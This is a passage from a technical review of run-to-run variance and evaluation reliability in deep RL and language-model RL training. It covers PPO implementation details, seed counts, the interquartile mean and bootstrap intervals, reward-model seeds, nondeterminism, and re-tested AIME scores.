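| Half-Cheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131) | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) |
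| Hopper | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) |
| Walker2d | 1,582 (901 to 2,174) | 2,285 (1,246 to 3,235) | 3,072 (2,957 to 3,183) | 2,926 (2,514 to 3,361) |
| Swimmer | 31 (21 to 46) | 50 (42 to 55) | 214 (141 to 287) | 107 (101 to 118) |

DDPG ranked first on Half-Cheetah and last on the other three environments, and TRPO did the reverse. Reporting only Half-Cheetah would have been misleading about both algorithms. With five runs each on Hopper, TRPO's score was known to within about 4%, but DDPG's was uncertain by a factor of almost four. On Swimmer, the return was a poor proxy for the intended behaviour, because an agent could reach about 130 by curling up and flailing without learning to swim.

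Different implementations of the same algorithm also produced different scores. With the same network, TRPO scored 1,939 on Half-Cheetah in its original code, 834 in a library called rllab and 205 in OpenAI Baselines, a widely used collection of RL code. Some of the differences came from choices about design and setup rather than programming accidents. According to the paper's supplement, the rllab version estimated values with a linear function instead of a neural network, and one comparison used larger batches for two of the three codebases. A reader who saw only "TRPO" in a results table could not have known about these differences.

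### How much of PPO's advantage came from the code

PPO was designed as a simpler successor to TRPO. TRPO limits the size of each update by solving a constrained optimisation problem. PPO instead computes the ratio ρ between the new and old probabilities of an action and maximises

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the action's advantage and the clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the action was better than expected, the incentive to favour it stops once its probability has risen by 20%. Many researchers credited this clipping for PPO's better results.

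In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined the standard PPO code and found nine implementation details that the PPO paper barely described or omitted. These included scaling the rewards, setting the initial weights in a special way, and lowering the learning rate during training. The researchers trained both PPO and TRPO with and without such details, and averaged each result over at least 80 agents.

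| Version | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 2,513 | 3,292 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,142 | 2,735 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 2,466 | 3,050 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,043 | 2,791 | 586 |

Earlier comparisons tested PPO with implementation details that TRPO lacked. On Hopper, that setup gives PPO a lead of 470 in reward. The lead is 47 when both algorithms have the details and 99 when neither does, so the details account for 79% to 90% of the gap.

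The share is less clear on the other two tasks. On Walker2d, PPO's lead of 501 falls to 242 if both algorithms have the details, and becomes a deficit of 56 if neither has them. On Humanoid, PPO leads by 220 in the usual comparison but trails by 224 when TRPO has the details too, because they help TRPO much more than PPO. The paper's general conclusion holds, since on every task the largest effect of the details exceeded the largest effect of switching algorithms. But its claim that the choice of algorithm had no significant impact is too strong, because the 95% intervals for PPO and TRPO do not overlap on Walker2d or Humanoid when both have the details.

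Later summaries have simplified these results further. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that PPO performs "indistinguishably" without clipping and that TRPO with the details "matches PPO". In the original figures, removing clipping made little difference on Humanoid (831 against 806) but reduced the score on Walker2d from 3,292 to 2,867, again with no overlap between the intervals. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO and for PPO without clipping but kept the standard set for ordinary PPO.

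These experiments had enough runs to make seed noise small. They exposed an error in attribution that more seeds would not have corrected. The PPO implementations in common use did outperform their TRPO counterparts, but mostly for reasons other than the proximal optimization named in the PPO paper's title.

### One agent, many scores

A trained agent's score can vary from game to game. In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues trained three algorithms on five Atari video games with ten seeds each, and had every trained agent play 100 games.

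On Breakout, the scores of PPO agents covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. Their mean, 209.3 ± 3.2, has a small standard error because it averages so many games. If that error was calculated from all 1,000 games, single games had a standard deviation of about 100. On Q\*bert, the scores of individual agents trained with the A2C algorithm had two peaks, and few games ended near the average of 2,425, which fell between the peaks. On Space Invaders, the two peaks appeared only when the researchers pooled the agents' scores, so the difference was between training seeds.

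Someone who tests each agent on only a few games cannot tell whether differences in score come from the seeds or from variation between games. In one of the sets that Clary and colleagues examined, all ten seeds produced agents with similar score distributions, but a handful of games from each could have made the seeds appear to differ. Playing more games takes far less computation than training more agents.

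### Published rankings after 100 runs

The largest re-examination of published deep-RL results used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play to learn each game. Most papers had reported three or five runs per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game. Including a variant of one algorithm and some extra runs, they trained 18,200 agents, using roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time. They then drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see what a typical paper might have reported.

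The usual summary was the median score across games, and it varied so much that 50 to 100 runs were necessary for a dependable comparison. Two published rankings appeared to be wrong:

- The published figures put an algorithm called OTR ahead of DER. With 100 runs, DER appeared to be better.
- CURL had also appeared to beat DER, but its developers had reported the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it rose far above CURL's published result. Under a common protocol, there was strong evidence that DER was the better algorithm.

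CURL's reported results used the checkpoint that scored best on the test itself. Those for another method, SUNRISE, used the best of eight hyperparameter settings for each game, and much of its lead over DER also disappeared once DER's settings were chosen the same way.

Some gains held up in repeated runs. For example, the advantage of the algorithm SPR over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more.

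Agarwal and colleagues also reanalysed runs that other researchers had supplied for three further benchmarks. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat. On the full Atari benchmark, the intervals for M-IQN and Rainbow overlapped heavily, although M-IQN had been reported to have the better median. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, the researchers calculated the chance that a run of the newer method would beat a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game. For several claimed improvements, this chance was only 50 to 70%, which is not the probability that the improvement is real. If scores are normal with the same standard deviation σ, 70% corresponds to a true gap of 0.74σ, and detecting a gap that small on a single game would take about 29 runs per method.

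Fixing the seeds did not make results repeatable. When the researchers trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the correlation between the two sets of scores was quite small, because the GPU computations were not deterministic. This is another reason to doubt that pairing runs by seed would remove much noise in language-model training.

### The interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues recommended two tools for studies with few runs. The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose an algorithm has two runs on each of four games, with scores scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is average human play.

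| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.3 | 7.5 | 4.4 |

The mean is 1.5, although seven of the eight scores are lower than that. The median of the four game averages is 0.65, and it would not change if the scores on game A fell to zero. The IQM is 0.725, which is the average of the four scores left (0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1) after removing the two lowest (0.1 and 0.2) and the two highest (1.3 and 7.5). If the exceptional run on game D had scored 2.5 instead of 7.5, the mean would fall to 0.875 and the IQM would stay the same.

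The stratified bootstrap puts an interval around such a summary. It draws runs with replacement from each game separately, as many as the study had for that game, and recomputes the IQM. One draw might give 0.5 and 0.5 for game A, 0.2 and 0.4 for B, 0.9 and 0.9 for C, and 1.3 and 7.5 for D, with an IQM of 0.7. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the IQMs form the interval, which here runs from 0.60 to 0.80. Every game stays in the sample, so the interval reflects chance variation between runs but not the choice of games.

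Two runs per game are too few for reliable bootstrap intervals. In checks on Atari 100k, three runs per game gave intervals that were too narrow, while ten gave good ones. Ten runs on each of the 26 games provide 260 separately trained agents. This result is consistent with the advice of Colas and colleagues to avoid the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, because their advice concerned a single task. Agarwal and colleagues also found that single games needed 20 to 30 runs or more.

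The IQM detected improvements with far fewer runs than the median did, but it ignores the worst quarter of the results.

### What a reliable ranking costs

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, kept the ordinary mean for this reason and asked how many runs a trustworthy ranking needs. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 simple tasks, about 334,000 times per algorithm-task pair (37 million runs in all), and treated the results as the true values. They then simulated 1,000 small studies at each of several sizes and checked how often the 95% bootstrap intervals were wrong.

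When every task had equal weight, the intervals became reliable only at around 50 to 100 runs per algorithm and task. Even at 100 runs, their average width was 0.15 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, which is too wide to separate similar algorithms. More tasks reduced the uncertainty. Jordan and colleagues estimated that influential papers that used one, three or five seeds would have needed at least 20 to 50 times more compute.

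Their threshold is higher than the ten runs of Agarwal and colleagues partly because they required all eight intervals to be correct at once and corrected for 112 comparisons. This makes each interval depend on rare extremes that small samples seldom contain. The tasks, algorithms and summary score also differed.

To save compute, *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) collects tracked experiments that researchers can reuse instead of retraining every comparison baseline. Jordan and colleagues proposed relying less on rankings. In their survey of RL papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91% of the empirical papers measured performance, and about 35% included controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Such controlled experiments can often answer their questions with far fewer runs because they don't have to establish which of several similar methods is best across many tasks.

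### How far the comparison with language models goes

None of these experiments involved a language model, and there are reasons to expect RL fine-tuning to vary less from run to run. Deep-RL agents usually start from random weights, and as Clary and colleagues note, unlucky weights or early actions can leave an agent stuck with a poor strategy. Fine-tuning runs normally start from one pretrained checkpoint that already solves some of the problems. In RLHF, a penalty also keeps the model near its starting point.

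Agarwal and colleagues report that limited training data made results on Atari more variable, because agents had little time to explore. This is evidence against the idea that short training might also reduce variability by giving runs less time to drift apart. The finding is less relevant to language models, because a pretrained model has less to discover. It probably still applies to problems the model almost never solves, where a few lucky answers early in training could determine what it learns.

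Language models are also harder to evaluate, because another 100 answers to the same 30 AIME problems do not provide new problems, whereas an Atari agent can play another 100 games with little extra compute. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five training runs on each of more than 50 Atari games would take over 1,000 GPU-days, and gave such compute requirements as the reason researchers use few runs. The same constraint applies to large language models, where even a second training run may be unaffordable.

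The findings about code apply most directly to RLHF, because it often uses PPO. Reward scaling, value clipping and learning-rate schedules are also choices in language-model training, so when a new algorithm is released with its own codebase, any of them may explain its gain. The deep-RL disputes, however, were mostly about whether one algorithm beat another. Nobody doubted that a trained Half-Cheetah ran better than an untrained one, so the disputes give much less reason to doubt a large gain over the model before RL.

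When applying the stratified bootstrap to language models, researchers should resample whole training runs, keeping each run's benchmark scores together. On Atari, researchers train a separate agent for each game, so luck on one game is independent of luck on another. Each trained language model is tested on every benchmark, so its scores are not independent. Suppose a team tests five training runs on ten benchmarks, and luck in each run shifts all ten scores equally. Drawing runs separately for each benchmark would treat the 50 scores as independent, and the interval for the average would be less than a third of its proper width. Resampling whole runs avoids this error but leaves only five independent observations.

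## How much repeated training runs of the same language-model recipe differ

Repeated training runs of the same language-model recipe are rare because a single run can take thousands of GPU-hours. Four studies from 2026 each trained one recipe with three seeds and reported standard deviations ranging from 0.2 to 6.9 percentage points, so no single σ suits the power formula for every recipe.

Two of the studies used RL. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs for competition problems. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test up to a certain input size, and 0 otherwise. They ran three versions of this reward with three seeds each, on 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models. In *DAGent*, Liu, Sun and Tan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter search agent that splits a research question into sub-tasks and adds new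 ones as results come in. They compared two RL algorithms, GRPO and a variant called DAGRPO, and also trained four simpler agents with GRPO.

The other two studies repeated supervised fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* taught a model to reason in Greek. In *PARETORSI-GYM* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), AI agents chose training data for a smaller model over five rounds. Supervised fine-tuning differs from RL, but it starts from the same kind of pretrained model and often comes just before RL.

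| Study | Model size | Training | Test | Noise from sampled answers | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 32B | RL, 6,000 steps | LiveCodeBench, all problems | yes, 10 per problem | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B | RL, 6,000 steps | LiveCodeBench, all problems | yes, 10 per problem | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 32B | RL, 6,000 steps | failure rates on 123 hard problems | yes, 10 per problem | 0.7 to 3.3 |
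| Liu and colleagues, DAGent | 8B | RL, 21 steps | three sets of 100 to 150 research tasks | no | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, other agents | 8B | RL | the same three sets | no | 1.3 to 3.0 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 36B, 4B active per token | SFT | 1,000 Greek questions | no | 4.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4B | SFT, up to five rounds | five subject tests | probably | 0.7 to 6.9 |

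### What the seeds changed

The Greek study gives the cleanest measurement. Its seed set the order of the training data and the initial values of the LoRA matrices (LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen). Testing used greedy decoding, so the standard deviation of 4.4 points across seeds comes from training. The paper compares the 7.7-point gap between its best and worst runs with a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and concludes that training variance is roughly twice as large. But the gap is a full range, while ±3.4 appears to be a 95% interval, which would be about ±3 points for 1,000 questions. If so, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds is about two and a half times that.

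Most of the Greek spread came from one bad run out of three. It scored 35.6 on logic, against 56.2 and 54.0 for the other two, and left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3%. All three runs reasoned in Greek throughout, and their reasoning was typically 132 to 152 words long. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it began answering "unknown" instead. Its results on the other two answer classes did not change. A shift like this moves the accuracy score by several points, although the model may reason as well as before.

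Zheng and colleagues started all runs of a given size from the same SFT checkpoint. They attribute the 7B model's larger spread to smaller models being more sensitive to initialisation, but this explanation doesn't fit well, because the seeds did not change the initial weights. The seeds could change only what happened during RL, such as the order of problems and the sampled answers.

The spread also includes evaluation noise. The test sampled ten answers to each of roughly 280 problems. If problem difficulty and sampling contribute equally to the variance, as assumed earlier, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The 32B model's spread of 0.2 to 0.5 points is no larger than that, so run-to-run variance in its overall accuracy was too small for this test to detect. For the 7B model, subtracting the sampling noise leaves a run-to-run standard deviation of perhaps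 0.4 to 0.8 points.

Repeated runs can differ more than their overall accuracy suggests. (The plot of these results is labeled "LCB-hard", but the average scores of about 62% must cover the whole benchmark, since 55 to 58% of answers on the hard problems were failures.) With the strictest reward, the share of wrong or crashing programs on hard problems averaged 49.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Sampling explains about one point of that. The share of programs that ran out of time or memory had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, so the remaining share (solved problems and unreadable answers) must have had one of at least 2.4 points.

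Liu and colleagues also tested with greedy decoding, but on two of their three benchmarks the agents used live web search, whose results can change from day to day. A language model judged the answers. Both the search results and the judge could add differences unrelated to training.

Wang and colleagues report nine data-selection runs, one for each combination of agent and model, and three training seeds per configuration. The seeds therefore seem to have repeated only the training on data that the agent had already chosen. If so, the spread across seeds leaves out the agent's own variability, which could be large, since two runs of the same agent on different models used datasets with little overlap.

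The repeated runs in all four studies shared a starting model and hyperparameters, so the figures probably understate how much results would differ if another team repeated the whole project.

### What explains the range

Some of the range is noise in the estimates, since three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues report 15 standard deviations, for three checkpoints on five tests, with a root mean square of 2.8 points. If scores were normal, the true value were 2.8 in every case and the estimates were independent, the smallest of the 15 would typically be about 0.6 and the largest about 5.0. The published extremes are 0.7 and 6.9. The largest is somewhat higher than expected, with about a 4% chance of arising this way, but the others are consistent with noise. Three runs are far too few to support the claim that "code varies by 6.9 points and medicine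 by 0.7".

However, chance cannot explain the difference between studies, because the variance in the Greek study is at least 77 times that of the 32B code model's overall accuracy. Differences in model size, benchmark size or training length do not explain the pattern either.

**Model size.** Zheng and colleagues found about twice as much spread at 7B as at 32B. This is only suggestive, because they ran three seeds per setting and the two models came from different developers and had different SFT data. The pattern does not hold across studies, since the 36B Greek model varied more than the 8B search agent. The Greek model uses only about 4 billion parameters for each token, and the paper does not establish whether this sparse design increases seed variance.

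**Benchmark size.** Small tests make scores noisier, but size alone doesn't explain how much the runs differ. The Greek study had by far the most questions and one of the largest spreads, while the search agents varied by 1 to 3 points on sets of 100 to 150 tasks. Size matters more when a test is very small and answers are sampled. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) used RL to shorten models' reasoning and tested them on AIME 2025. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% before training, then 30.0% with one version of the method and 33.3% with another, so the three results differ by at most one problem. With one sampled answer per problem, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of almost 6 points on such a test, so a 5-point spread across training seeds would not be evidence that the trained models differ in ability.

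**Training length.** The 32B code model had the smallest spread between runs after thousands of RL steps, while the search agent varied more after only 21 updates, so longer training did not always mean more variation. However, step counts are a crude measure of how far a model moves, because learning rates differ. Zheng and colleagues used a very low rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for full RL training, while the Greek study used 2 × 10⁻⁴ for its LoRA matrices, and these two rates are not directly comparable.

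A better explanation may be that some recipes are close to a point where the model's behaviour changes abruptly. The bad Greek run stopped giving answers in the requested form. Zeng and colleagues describe a similar risk in RL, where too much pressure to be brief can make a model repeat itself, so its answers get longer while its accuracy collapses. A recipe that sometimes crosses such a point will have a large standard deviation even if its successful runs are nearly identical. This would also fit the results in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, where the RL seeds differed widely on only one of five benchmarks. But nobody has tested this explanation with enough runs to count the failures.

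RL may remove some of the variance left by SFT. In a later stage of the Greek project, RL with verifiable rewards reduced the share of missing answer lines from 24% to 2.5%, while a control with random rewards showed no such change. If missing answer lines cause much of the spread after SFT, RL could narrow that spread. Testing this would require running RL on models from several SFT seeds.

### Gains that exceeded the spread

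The largest effects in these studies are clear even with three seeds. Zheng and colleagues studied how the strictness of the tests used as a reward changes a model's mistakes. On hard problems, 17.3 ± 1.3% of programs ran out of time or memory with a lenient reward, compared with 8.7 ± 0.9% with the strictest, a difference of about nine standard errors. But the lenient reward produced fewer wrong or crashing programs, 37.5 ± 0.7% compared with 49.0 ± 3.3%, a difference of almost six standard errors. Overall accuracy was the same to within 0.1 points, so that score alone would not have shown a real effect of training.

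Liu and colleagues' search agent scored 9.6, 6.8 and 5.7 points higher after RL training with DAGRPO than before it, differences of 6 to 17 standard errors. The advantage of DAGRPO over ordinary GRPO is less certain.

| Benchmark | GRPO | DAGRPO | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 ± 1.2 | 49.6 ± 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| GAIA | 50.8 ± 1.1 | 53.4 ± 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
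| xbench-DeepSearch | 63.0 ± 1.0 | 65.7 ± 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The significance threshold for comparing three runs with three is 2.78 standard errors, so two of the three differences are significant. But both DAGent versions had unusually small spreads compared with the four simpler agents, which may be partly luck. The root mean square of the standard deviations across all six agents and three benchmarks is 1.9 points. If that is closer to the true run-to-run standard deviation, only the 3.6-point gain is significant.

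The paper's tests of individual components are weaker still, because they compare one run without a component to the three-run average with it. Removing a penalty for badly formed plans lowered scores on the three benchmarks by 1.6, 1.0 and 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller differences are within seed noise, but rely on the fact that all three scores fell. That agreement adds little evidence, because the three scores without the penalty come from one checkpoint.

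The results of Wang and colleagues vary in the same way. Data chosen by the Claude Code agent raised the 4B model's code score from 65.0 to 71.9 ± 2.0 at the checkpoint that did best on separate practice tests. This gain is six standard errors, well above the threshold of 4.30 for three runs against a fixed baseline. The gain in medicine, from 39.4 to 43.7 ± 2.7, is below that threshold. Data chosen by the Codex agent appeared to lower the code score by 1.2 points, but the standard deviation was 6.9, so the true effect could easily be a gain or a much larger loss.

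Besides running more seeds, researchers can establish an effect by comparing varied models trained with and without a given step. The Greek study compared 15 separately trained models, some with a second phase of training on direct answers and some without. Skipping that phase raised scores by 6.9 points on average (p = 0.0008). Because the models also differed in other ways, the result does not depend on one lucky run or one dataset.

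### Reward models have seeds too

RLHF has a source of variance that RLVR mostly lacks, because its reward comes from another trained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this variance by pretraining several copies of the same language model with different seeds, then fine-tuning each copy several times on the same human preferences. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on answers like those in the preference dataset.

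The reward models disagreed more when scoring answers from a policy (the model being trained) that RL had moved away from its starting point. Preference data determines how to rank the answers it contains but leaves many possible ways of scoring other answers. One reward model might learn to favour a confident tone and another length, and the two would agree as long as confident answers in the data were also long. They would disagree once RL produced answers with only one of these properties. Reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than those that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

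A policy could score higher on the reward model used to train it without scoring higher on another reward model fitted to the same preferences. Two teams could follow the same RLHF recipe and get different policies because their reward models had different errors.

Repeating only the RL stage does not reveal this variance. Suppose R is the variance in final quality due to the reward model and T is the variance due to the RL run. With m reward models and n RL runs in total, divided equally among them, the variance of the average result is

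variance = R/m + T/n

If both standard deviations are 3 points, the standard error is 3.3 points for five RL runs that share one reward model and 1.9 points for five runs that each have their own. A reader would think the first design equally precise, because the spread between its five runs reflects only T.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models generalised better than single reward models, and that ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than those with different fine-tuning seeds. Some errors remained because every member of the ensemble shared them. These errors are a bias rather than a source of variance, so repeating the recipe with new seeds will not expose them either.

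In RLVR, a program that compares two numbers always gives the same result and needs no retraining. In practice, RLVR rewards are not always this reliable. Liu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the search agent's final answer was correct, so their reward could depend on that judge's mistakes, although all the runs used the same judge. Time limits can also make a reward unstable, since code that barely meets the limit on one machine may fail on a busier one.

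### Repeated runs at large scale

One full RL run of Zheng and colleagues' 32B reasoning model took about 11,000 GPU-hours. Repeating it with three seeds for each of three rewards was among the more compute-intensive checks of variation between seeds.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used repeated runs to put an error margin on a forecast. Their project took more than 400,000 GPU-hours and asked whether the early part of an RL run can predict how well the recipe will eventually do. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on held-out problems:

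R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, B controls how steeply it rises, and C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half the total gain. Two recipes can have the same ceiling but approach it at different speeds.

To see how much the fitted ceiling, A, varies by chance, the researchers ran their main recipe three times. They concluded that A has an error margin of about ±0.02, or two points of pass rate. They therefore treated recipes whose ceilings differed by less than that as equally good in the long run, and compared how efficiently they reached the ceiling. Many of the design choices they tested affected efficiency more than the ceiling.

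Most comparisons of RL algorithms use repeated runs less carefully than this, but the margin comes from three runs of one recipe. The researchers applied it to many other recipes, some of which may be less stable. They also measured it on 1,000 held-out problems similar to the training problems, with 16 sampled answers each, so it would be too narrow for a 30-problem test such as AIME.

A large study with a margin of error of two points can show that one recipe's ceiling is five or ten points higher than another's, but it cannot rank recipes that differ by only one point, which is about the size of many published improvements to GRPO.

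### Why a fixed seed does not fix the run

Using the same seed gives two runs the same random numbers, but their calculations can still round differently. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, such rounding differences changed the answers of models that had already been trained. During RL, they can also change what the model learns.

He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced much of the nondeterminism to batch size, which changes with server load. They asked a 235-billion-parameter model the same question 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though generation was slower.

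In RL, a different answer leads to a different update. Suppose a model samples four answers to a problem and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives the first answer an advantage of +1.73. In a second run with the same seed, a rounding difference changes one word early in the second answer, which ends up correct. The rewards are now 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the first answer's advantage falls to +1.00, even though its text is the same. The two runs now have different weights after the update, so they will also write different answers to the next problems.

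In large training systems, timing also varies between runs. In the asynchronous set-up of Zheng and colleagues, some GPUs generate answers while others update the weights, and the generating GPUs receive new weights only every four steps. How quickly each GPU finishes its work can affect which version of the model generates a given answer and which update the answer contributes to. For an agent that searches the web or runs programs, results also depend on how fast outside systems respond and what they return.

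The measured spread between training seeds therefore includes these effects as well as the intended random choices. Researchers could separate the two by training several times with the same seed and comparing that spread with the spread across different seeds. In deep RL, Agarwal and colleagues found that scores from repeated runs were only weakly correlated even when the seeds were the same, and this may also be true of language models. If so, others would need the saved weights, not just the seed, to recover the checkpoint behind a reported gain.

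## Re-testing released models under one evaluation protocol

When developers release a model's weights, other researchers can re-test it without repeating the training. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested mathematical reasoning models from many developers, whose own tests had used different software, prompts and numbers of sampled answers. Four small RL-trained models scored lower on AIME 2024 than their developers had reported.

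| Model | Developer's score | Re-tested score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 37.0 | −6.1 |
| FastCuRL-1.5B | 43.1 | 36.3 | −6.8 |
| II-Thought-1.5B | 34.2 | 32.0 | −2.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | −17.0 |

All four developers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill), a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers. R1-Distill scored 28.7 in the re-test, so the four models' gains, in table order, were 8.3, 7.6, 3.3 and 1.0 points. Open-RS3's original 46.7% is exactly 14 problems out of 30, which suggests a single answer per problem and perhaps a lucky run. But Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 answers per problem for this model, and with that many, luck could not explain a 17-point drop.

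### Twenty evaluation seeds per model

Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured how much a score changes when only the evaluation seed changes. They tested nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 problems from another American school competition) and MATH-500. R1-Distill and five RL-trained versions of it had 1.5 billion parameters each. The other three models had 7 billion parameters each and were trained with supervised fine-tuning.

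The paper's text gives the standard deviation of pass@1 as 5 to 15 points. On AIME, however, the evaluation seed alone cannot cause a standard deviation of 15, because a score based on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers has a standard deviation of at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 points. The 15 may be the gap between a model's best and worst seeds. With 20 seeds, that gap averages 3.7 standard deviations, so a 15-point gap would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4. Most AIME standard deviations in the paper's results table are also near or below 5 points, such as 4.8 for R1-Distill and 5.5 for STILL-3, another RL-trained version of R1-Distill.

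Figures from other teams vary widely, mainly because some average several answers per problem before computing the spread:

- *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) splits 128 answers per problem into 16 sets of eight.
- *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives scores for two models under three evaluation seeds, with eight answers per problem.
- *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) gives standard deviations for averages of 16, 32 and 64 answers.
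- Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, tested fixed checkpoints with three evaluation seeds and 32 answers per problem.
- *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) covers four evaluation rounds, apparently with one answer per problem in each.

Averaging n answers per problem divides the standard deviation by √n. Multiplying each published standard deviation by √n therefore converts it to the value for a single pass through AIME 2024.

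| Source | Answers per problem | Standard deviation (points) | Equivalent for one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, four models | 1 | 4.8 to 6.6 | 4.8 to 6.6 |
| *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* | 1 | 6.0 to 8.0 | 6.0 to 8.0 |
| *Stepwise Think-Critique* | 8 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* | 8 | 2.0 and 2.4 | 5.6 and 6.9 |
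| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | 16, 32, 64 | 1.8, 1.2, 0.7 | 7.2, 6.8, 5.6 |
| Gkountouras and colleagues | 32 | 0.7 to 1.2 | 4.0 to 6.8 |
| Olmo 3, from Lambert's table | 32 | 0.54 | 3.1 |

The published figures differ by a factor of 15, but the single-pass equivalents differ by less than a factor of three. Some of the remaining difference is real, because a model that solves the same problems every time has less sampling noise. Some also comes from estimating a standard deviation from only three or four tests.

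Averaging over more seeds reduces noise gradually, with no threshold. If the standard deviation is 5 points for one seed, it is 2.2 for an average of five, 1.6 for ten, 0.9 for 30 and 0.6 for 64. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe averaging as reliable only beyond a threshold, and recommend at least 30 seeds. That is enough to measure a five-point difference on those 30 problems, but not a one-point difference.

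Pass@8 is much noisier than pass@1 when both are computed from the same eight answers. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 was 2.0 points for pass@1 and 5.5 for pass@8. Pass@8 is noisier because eight answers to a problem provide eight samples for estimating pass@1 but only one for estimating pass@8.

Evaluation seeds matter far less on large benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic language models, reports standard deviations over three evaluation seeds. These averaged 0.2 points or less on the large benchmarks, while the most variable benchmarks tended to be small, such as one with 100 questions. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares signal with noise for each benchmark used to guide base model training. It drops the noisiest benchmarks and removes a benchmark from the average if noise dominated its result.

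### Sampling settings, answer length and prompts

Hochlehnert and colleagues then varied one setting at a time, using ten seeds on AIME and AMC and three on MATH-500. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 changed accuracy by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p, changed it by up to 8 points.

These are the largest effects across nine models and three benchmarks, so they are partly due to chance. If the setting had no effect and single-seed scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, ten-seed averages at 11 settings would still span about 5 points on AIME, and the widest span among nine models would be about 7. The temperature effect is well above that, but the top-p effect is not. Accuracy generally rose with top-p on all three benchmarks, which suggests a real effect smaller than 8 points. Higher temperatures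 gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores.

A low limit on answer length cuts off models that write out long reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried limits from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens and found that low limits reduced accuracy by amounts that varied with the model and benchmark. Wrong answers also tended to be longer than correct ones. This was true even of answers of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens that were not cut off, so the limit does not explain all the errors.

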